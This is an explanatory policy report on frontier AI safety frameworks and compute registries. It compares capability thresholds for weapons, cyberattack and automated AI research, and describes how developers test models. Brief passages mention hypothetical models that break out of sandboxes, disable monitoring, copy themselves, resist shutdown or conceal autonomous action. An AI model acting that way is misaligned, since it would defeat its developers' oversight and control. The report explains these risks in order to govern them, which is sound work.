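# Frontier AI safety frameworks and compute registries: capability thresholds, safeguards and their feasibility across jurisdictions

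## What are frontier safety frameworks and compute registries?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes dangerous abilities its future models might have and promises specific protections if they do. A compute registry records who owns AI chips, where they are and, in some proposals, what they are used for. At least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025. Compute registries are mostly still proposals, although a few governments have begun to collect some of the information one would contain.

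### From chips to a working model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and together the model weights hold everything the model has learned. To train the model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and when it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better next time. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips fill data centres, which some developers own and others rent. In the second stage, which takes less computing and more human labour, the developer refines the model with selected examples and feedback on its answers. Building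 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

People in the field measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Chips differ in speed, so people compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

The finished weights are a file that the developer can use in several ways. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an app or a connection to other companies' software. It can publish the file, making the model "open-weight", which means anyone can download it and the developer cannot recall it. It can also use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment and often happens before any release. In every case, running the model requires chips, though far fewer than training it did.

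This leaves three places where control is possible: the weights, access to the model, and the chips.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other machines without paying to train it, and the developer's filters and rules no longer apply there. The same is true when a developer chooses to publish the weights. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that people can use and modify open-weight models with no oversight from the original developer, and that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year.

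Developers can control access to a model as long as its weights stay on their servers. Each customer request passes through those servers, so the developer can refuse it, filter the answer, check who the customer is or close the account. These controls do little about internal deployment, where the users are the company's own staff and software.

Chips, by contrast, can be controlled before a dangerous model exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report, makes the standard argument for doing so. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that took part, large-scale computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. A data centre for training leading models is hard to hide because it covers the area of a football field and draws as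 much electricity as a small town. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which nobody can do with a published idea, and inspectors can count chips. Some steps in making chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear products that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only a small share of chips would come under scrutiny, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

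The argument has weakened somewhat since then. Developers can now spread training over several data centres, and they can train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues concluded that many AI projects depend less on large central facilities than before. They also pointed out that distillation requires a stronger model, so it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

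### The conditional promise

Most frameworks are built around rules of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model.

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer writes that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company will tighten its security, restrict what users can get from the model and monitor use in real time. The company then trains a new model and tests it for this ability. If the model falls well short of the threshold, work continues as before. If the model reaches it, the company must apply the listed safeguards. Some of these contain the model by keeping its weights and actions within limits the developer has set. Others reduce what a malicious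 customer could extract from it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must delay the release, and some frameworks also require it to stop development.

Several developers add a safety case at this point. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them.

Three dangers recur across the frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Developers watch for the last partly because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement.

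Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in 2023 why the promise is written as a conditional by comparing AI models to cars. If each new model of car might turn out to have a power nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost, the maker would need a way to check for such powers and a plan for dealing with any it found. A conditional promise also lets people agree on what should happen if dangerous models arrive, even if they disagree about when that will be. A company that expects no danger for ten years gives up little by signing.

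The drawback of these if-then commitments is that the developer decides whether the "if" has been met. It chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results. Experience in 2025 was mildly encouraging on this point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after tests could not rule out that they would give meaningful help with biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three reported applying stronger safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

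### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. It called such a document a responsible scaling policy. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* quotes a definition in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve.

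Anthropic (2023) put the first frontier safety framework into effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, which the company defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens, but warned that its policy, unlike those fairly stable levels, would need rapid revision. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed questions to ask of any such policy, including whether outsiders could verify that a company was keeping its commitments and whether the company could change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023.

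The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Most were American, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

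Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. A company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model would be used, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. The commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

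Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number had more than doubled within the year. The list includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories and omits IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Without Zhipu, it has no Chinese developer, although 17 Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

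The twelve documents also differ in content, despite their common name. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere and Nvidia focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since begun to require some of what companies first offered voluntarily.

### Four kinds of register

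Writers on this subject use "registry" for several different records. Suppose a company buys 50,000 chips, installs them in a rented building in Malaysia and spends three months training a model.

A compute registry, in the proper sense, is a register of chips. It would record the chips' owner, number and site as soon as they arrived, even if nobody had trained a model on them yet.

The developer would report to an authority how many FLOP a training run used. Governments usually tie this duty to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, so that small projects need not report.

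A workload log is much more detailed. Running continuously for 90 days, the 50,000 chips would provide 108 million chip-hours. The log would list each job, its purpose and its share of those hours, so a reader could see how much went to training the new model, safety research and answering customers.

A model registry is a government database of models and their developers. It might record each model's name, developer and some test results, but nothing about chips.

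No international register of chips exists. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) proposed one, along with reports of training compute and workload monitoring that would protect privacy. It warned that a badly designed system could intrude on privacy or concentrate power, and advised excluding small-scale and non-AI computing.

Some partial chip records are appearing, mostly as a by-product of US export controls. A rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many graphics processors they import. The trade minister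 said this duty would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring its data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

Finland's government has proposed a compulsory register of data centres with at least 0.5 megawatts of computing equipment, to start in April 2027. Operators would report ownership, location, capacity and intended use, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026). They already report energy figures to an EU database, but neither the register nor the database would show how many AI chips a data centre holds.

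The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report training runs to the European Commission when a model exceeds a compute threshold. China has had a partial model registry since 2023, because companies must file many public generative AI services with the internet regulator.

Workload logs that outsiders can check are still a proposal. The most developed recent version is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and he presents the scheme as a first step towards that. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and service to customers, and independent auditors would verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can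 see are doing the work the company claims, and that there are no other chips. A log is therefore reliable only if the chip inventory is complete, so the scheme also needs some form of chip register.

### Why the two belong together

A framework applies only to the developer that wrote it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published what they will do if they find that a model can help a novice build a weapon. A company with the same number of chips but no framework has published no such plan, and governments may not even know that it has the chips. A registry could help to fill this gap by showing who else is able to build such a model, and therefore whom to ask for a framework or whom to regulate. The gap is significant when open-weight models trail the leading models by less than a year, because one developer's restraint then delays dangerous capabilities for only a limited time.

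Many frameworks contain a promise to stop, but outsiders can't easily check a promise to stop training without knowing what a company's chips are doing. Lifland argues that under nearly every scheme for slowing AI development short of switching the chips off, the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He has medium confidence in this argument. It seems sound for promises about training, but weaker for promises such as filtering customers' requests, which an outsider can test by sending requests.

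A registry would show what a company is able to do, though, which may differ from what it does. A company may hold 50,000 chips and use them only to serve models that others trained. The owner of the chips may also not be the user. Companies rent computing power across borders, which is why the American rule of November 2026 covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of it to companies headquartered in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, said that firms supplying only the building and its infrastructure may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the machines. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. A registry that listed only owners would miss any developer that rents computing power, including those with no framework.

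## How do developers define the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe their capability thresholds in a few sentences of ordinary prose, then decide whether a given model fits the description. That decision depends heavily on words such as "novice", "significantly" and "expected harm". Because the companies use different wording, one model could cross a threshold at one company and none at another.

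### The current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, the fifth edition in under five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three texts, and its second version dates from 15 April 2025.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework because its upcoming models needed a broader approach. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. These change the procedure, but the thresholds still appear to be the ones from April 2025. A separate document that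 OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet Californian and European law keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regretted their removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because they had helped readers compare models that were not yet dangerous.

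Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. It calls these minimums Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that begin at a lower level of capability.

Anthropic's policy lists four dangerous abilities or uses of AI rather than a series of levels. For each, it gives the company's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic has dropped the figures that its first policy used to define a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk now means the most severe harms from AI, such as existential threats, and Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning.

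The table gives the thresholds for the three dangers that recur across the frameworks.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. **Novel weapons:** lets a well-resourced team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise take one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. | **High:** gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human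 intervention. | **Tracked:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. **Critical:** helps such actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Both also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. |
| Cyberattack | No threshold. | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. | **Critical:** gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
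| Automation of AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. | **High:** is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. | **Acceleration:** AI development that uses the model runs substantially faster than historical rates. **Automation:** can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. |

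OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if it meets certain published criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. It must enable an outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

Developers leave some dangers out of their capability thresholds, and they differ on which ones. OpenAI lists help with nuclear and radiological weapons as a topic for further research, along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It moved political persuasion out of its framework, whereas Google DeepMind has an exploratory Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

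### Novices and experts

An AI model could let many more people build existing biological and chemical weapons, or let a few capable people build something worse. OpenAI's two capability levels follow this split. At High, the company expects more frequent attacks with known agents by terrorists and other non-state groups. At Critical, it fears a new agent that could kill millions of people. Such an agent would be as dangerous as those in the highest-risk class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control, which spread easily and kill a large share of their victims.

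Anthropic makes a similar division but defines the expert case more precisely. Its threshold for novel weapons covers agents that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It assumes the attackers are a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can supply the scarce expertise the team lacks, from designing the agent through testing, formulating and spreading it. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

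This wording dates from May 2026, when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better. In March 2025, the equivalent threshold concerned moderately resourced state programmes. The new text is easier to test, since a company could compare recent PhDs who use the model with the specialists it is supposed to replace. However, Anthropic assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. If the main barrier is materials or hands-on laboratory practice, even a very knowledgeable model might do little to lower it.

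Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources but not their training, so a virologist and a student with the same small budget fall into the same group. This omission matters when a model helps only one of them.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds differ mainly in how well defended the target is and how independently the model works. A model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended businesses. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to a program's maker and turn them into working attacks on many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal.

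The definition gives no number for "many", and even "without human intervention" can be read more or less strictly. When OpenAI first placed a model at this level, in September 2026, it explained in *Path to Astra* that the model could do such work "without a person guiding each step". That condition is slightly looser, because a person might guide some of the steps. It is also more cautious, since more models would meet it.

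OpenAI's second reason for watching this ability is that a model able to break out of a restricted computing environment or disable monitoring could undermine the company's defences against every other danger. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety commitments, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against the model itself pursuing the wrong goals. He was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set its thresholds, especially for cyber.

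Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack, so a model that could break into a power grid unaided would not cross any of its four thresholds by that ability alone. The ability could still count towards the row on misaligned AI, which covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and concealing it. Anthropic also has other policies for risks that this one does not cover. But its thresholds don't specify what degree of cyber ability the company considers catastrophic, even though cyber is the area where OpenAI first reported a model at its highest level.

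### Automating AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does the work of AI researchers. The texts contain more numbers for this threshold, but those numbers measure different things.

Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if the pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic compares the pace it observes or expects with the pace it would have forecast, and also with the fastest progress it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

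Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would need an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one, to have doubled its pace. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because researchers who work twice as fast may just wait longer for their experiments to run if chips are scarce. Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026, after readers noticed that the February text could have either meaning.

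Anthropic had to clarify the threshold again in July. Suppose new ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to its old rate. The tools would account for half of all progress, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that a steady pace may well continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision is defensible, but it lets a developer become very dependent on AI for research without crossing the threshold by this route.

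OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speed-up. For example, progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks, and that rate would have to continue for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

If progress ran at three times its 2024 rate for a year, mostly because of AI tools, and no earlier period had been faster, it would very probably cross Anthropic's threshold, and also Google DeepMind's on most readings of "substantially". It would not meet OpenAI's fivefold test, but OpenAI could still reach Critical by judging that it had a superhuman research scientist.

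Cost can reverse the order in which a system meets the two developers' thresholds. A system that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would satisfy Anthropic's condition but hardly Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind's text also refers to the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities. This probably means every such team, but it could mean that one team is enough.

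### Capabilities, risks, outcomes and scores

Most of these thresholds describe what a model could do. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 were free to choose other kinds, and several of the texts above use more than one kind.

Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels are partly risk thresholds, because they depend on expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so it depends on the world as well as on the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten trained people a year tried to carry out an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model raised each one's chance of success from 1% to 5%, it would add 0.4 successful attacks a year, or 4,000 expected deaths. If a hundred untrained people also tried, and the model raised each one's chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would add another 0.01 attacks a year, or 100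 expected deaths. A risk threshold takes all the relevant factors into account, but nobody knows how many people would try, and a company can reach almost any answer by changing that one figure. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on what the model can do for a certain kind of person.

An outcome threshold depends on something that has already happened. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only when AI development that uses the model has sped up. This is easier to establish than a hypothetical ability, but it gives a later warning. OpenAI therefore calls its own threshold of a fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading indicator, the superhuman researcher. Anthropic addresses the delay by also counting a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects but has not yet observed.

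Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a model is used. A model that doesn't meet it could do so later, without further training, if the company gives it access to the systems that train its successors. This seems the right choice for a danger that depends on trust and access, but it means that tests before release cannot permanently settle whether a model meets the threshold.

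Meta and xAI have relied less on descriptions of capability. In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. xAI's August 2025 version used test scores, including a limit of one in twenty on the share of restricted questions that a model answers. Such a score measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so a developer can meet the limit by training the model to refuse, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Amazon and Microsoft have kept to descriptions of capability, much like the three companies in the table.

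OpenAI now proposes a score that would apply to the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the log-perplexity is

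−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and a lower value means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use the natural logarithm, as the formula does, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on a geometric average, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

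OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers use perplexity alongside other tests to define a series of shared thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing.

Perplexity is a continuous number, so a developer can see when a model is approaching a limit. But Pachocki himself listed serious weaknesses. Developers train and test on different text, so their scores are not directly comparable. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. The score also does not predict performance on particular tasks, so it would not show whether a model could help build a weapon. For now, the measure is one company's proposal, and it looks more useful as a limit on general ability than as a replacement for thresholds on weapons or cyberattacks.

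### Warning levels

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to try to avoid discovering only after release that a model has crossed a Critical Capability Level. These thresholds may combine test results, expert opinion and other evidence, and they trigger an alert when a model might reach a critical level before its next scheduled assessment. The company then analyses the model more closely and prepares a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

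The Tracked Capability Levels cover dangers that are real but less than severe, and they bring proportionate safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) revised its critical levels to single out the threats that need the strictest handling, which left lesser threats without a named level until the tracked levels were added. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the tracked levels among the main improvements of the April 2026 version. So far they exist only for weapons and for a model's capacity to understand its situation and evade basic oversight, not for cyberattacks.

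Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model's effective scale could still grow about sixfold before it became dangerous. The company dropped this numerical buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right size. In the same revision, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint that would lead to more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards.

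Version 3.4 has no such intermediate step for AI research, though Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. OpenAI already has one. By the time a model reaches its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety research that the Critical level would require. An early level seems particularly valuable for AI research because the danger is acceleration, which leaves less time to react as the threshold approaches.

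### Compared with what?

Developers judge how much a model helps an attacker against a baseline of what the attacker would have had without it. For its High level for weapons, OpenAI uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. All three baselines are fixed, so a model's assessed risk does not fall when a rival releases something equally dangerous.

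The alternative is to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. Absolute risk is the whole danger, even if others also contribute to it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and five developers release models in turn, each raising that chance by one percentage point. The fifth model raises the attacker's chance by five points compared with having no AI, but by only one point compared with the fourth model. Every developer could truthfully say its own model added little risk, even though the chance of success rose from 1% to 6%.

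Marginal risk is still the right quantity for some decisions. If the fourth model in the example is open-weight, a company that holds back the fifth reduces the risk by only one percentage point, and its customers lose whatever good the fifth model might do. But marginal risk is misleading when companies use it to measure how much danger there now is.

Anthropic distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk fairly well. It promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when this is significant even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also explain what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment.

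Google DeepMind considers marginal risk after a model has crossed a threshold. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. It may also apply less security than it recommends if comparable models have less. Rivals' actions can therefore change how DeepMind responds when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't change how the threshold is defined.

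Comparisons with a fixed baseline also become more artificial every year. To measure how much a model helps compared with the tools of 2021, a company needs a comparison group that works without later AI, which is now part of ordinary search engines and laboratory software. A fixed baseline is still better than one that rises with each release, because it shows how far the danger has grown.

### A model that helps trained biologists

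A hypothetical model illustrates the differences. Virologists with a doctorate who use it can plan experiments and fix failed ones as well as colleagues with ten more years of experience. People with only an undergraduate degree in biology do barely better with it than with the tools of 2021, because its advice assumes laboratory skills they lack.

The model probably does not cross Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds and gives an undergraduate degree as an example. On the natural reading, it does not reach OpenAI's High level either. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A virologist has that and more, but the company presumably means people who have only that. A laboratory technician or a student halfway through a doctorate might or might not count as a novice. If the model helps such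 people greatly, whether it reaches the High level may depend on whom OpenAI recruits for its tests.

The threshold for novel weapons is harder to judge. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold only if a well-funded team could use it to complete the whole path from design to spread without the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need. Ten extra years of experience might make up for the missing specialist at one stage but not at the others. A model that only saves the team time would not cross the threshold.

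OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". The wording leaves unclear whether "enable" means making the impossible possible or making the difficult much easier. It also gives no baseline, unlike the wording for High, although OpenAI's general criteria suggest the tools of about 2021. High is about novices, while Critical is about experts. Under the looser meaning of "enable", a model that makes this work much easier only for experts could therefore reach Critical without reaching High. OpenAI's rule would then be to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the stricter meaning, the same model might cross no biological threshold.

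Google DeepMind's critical level is the most likely of these thresholds to apply. A virologist with a modest budget counts as an attacker with low to medium resources, and in the invented figures above, a few trained people added far more expected deaths than many untrained ones. The result depends on the company's reference scenarios, which the threshold does not list. The model might stay below the threshold if those scenarios include only untrained attackers, but it probably crosses the critical level, or at least the tracked one, if they include a disaffected scientist.

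The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover a trained virologist who uses this model to make a known agent, because some apply only to novices and the others only to novel agents. The model would help such a virologist a great deal, and a known agent is presumably an easier project than a new one. These are reasons to cover the case, even though few people have such training and some of them could make a known agent without help. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so by adding a threshold for known weapons that applies to attackers with any level of training.

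## How does a developer decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

A developer tests the model and compares the results with levels it set beforehand, and senior staff then judge what the results mean. No single test is conclusive. Developers cannot have a model help build a real weapon as a test, so they test parts of the task and infer the rest.

### From threat scenario to decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that developers commonly begin with a threat scenario, which describes how someone might use a model to cause severe harm. They usually write it with specialists, who also look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most attackers would fail without help. If the specialists think novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer can test whether the model supplies those skills.

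Automated tests come next, because a computer can run and mark them quickly. Sometimes the developer only needs to compare the results with an older model's. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology than one the company has already judged safe, there is little reason to test further. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests, notes that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Such a comparison doesn't work in the most important case, when a model is more capable than any the company has built before.

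Developers test such a model with people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and follow up on promising answers, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. In a human trial, the developer gives some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then sets both groups the same task. In a hypothetical trial where 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model triples the success rate. The most ambitious trials use safe substitutes to simulate a long stretch of the attack. This means developers don't have to guess correctly which step is the bottleneck, but the trials are slow and need many participants.

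Testers must also draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. Because refusals can hide a model's abilities, developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, and give it software tools and plenty of time. If they do this badly, the model gets a low score that looks the same as that of a model without the ability.

Staff then compare the results with an alert level and decide whether to test further, prepare safeguards or declare the threshold crossed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, and specifying who is accountable for the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to the company's leaders, who also have a commercial interest in selling the model.

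### Where to set the alert level

A developer must set its alert level lower if models improve faster or if it tests them less often. Suppose, for example, that ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months. Ability then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so a model just below the alert level at one test could be 2.8 times as able by the next. The alert level must therefore be no higher than 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the dangerous level.

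More generally, if t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time,

alert level ÷ dangerous level = 2^(−t/d)

If preparing safeguards takes a further two months, the developer needs eight months' warning. Ability grows fourfold in that time, so the alert level falls to 25%. If safeguards were already prepared and the developer tested monthly, the alert level could be 84%. Monthly testing is practical for automated tests but hardly practical for human trials.

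The calculation assumes that ability is measured on a scale where "twice as much" means something. The length of task that a model can complete is such a scale, but an exam score isn't, because a model that answers 35% of the questions correctly does not have 35% of the dangerous ability. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem by comparing models with human experts. On several of its biology tests, it sets an "indicative threshold" at the score that about 80% of experts do not exceed. This works as an alert level, but nobody knows how far it is from the point at which a model could really help someone build a weapon.

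### Acting without proof

Tests can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. A single working attack shows that a model can attack, but a hundred failures might only show that the testers allowed too little time or provided the wrong tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's test results as a lower bound on what the model might do, and the same is true of any developer's tests.

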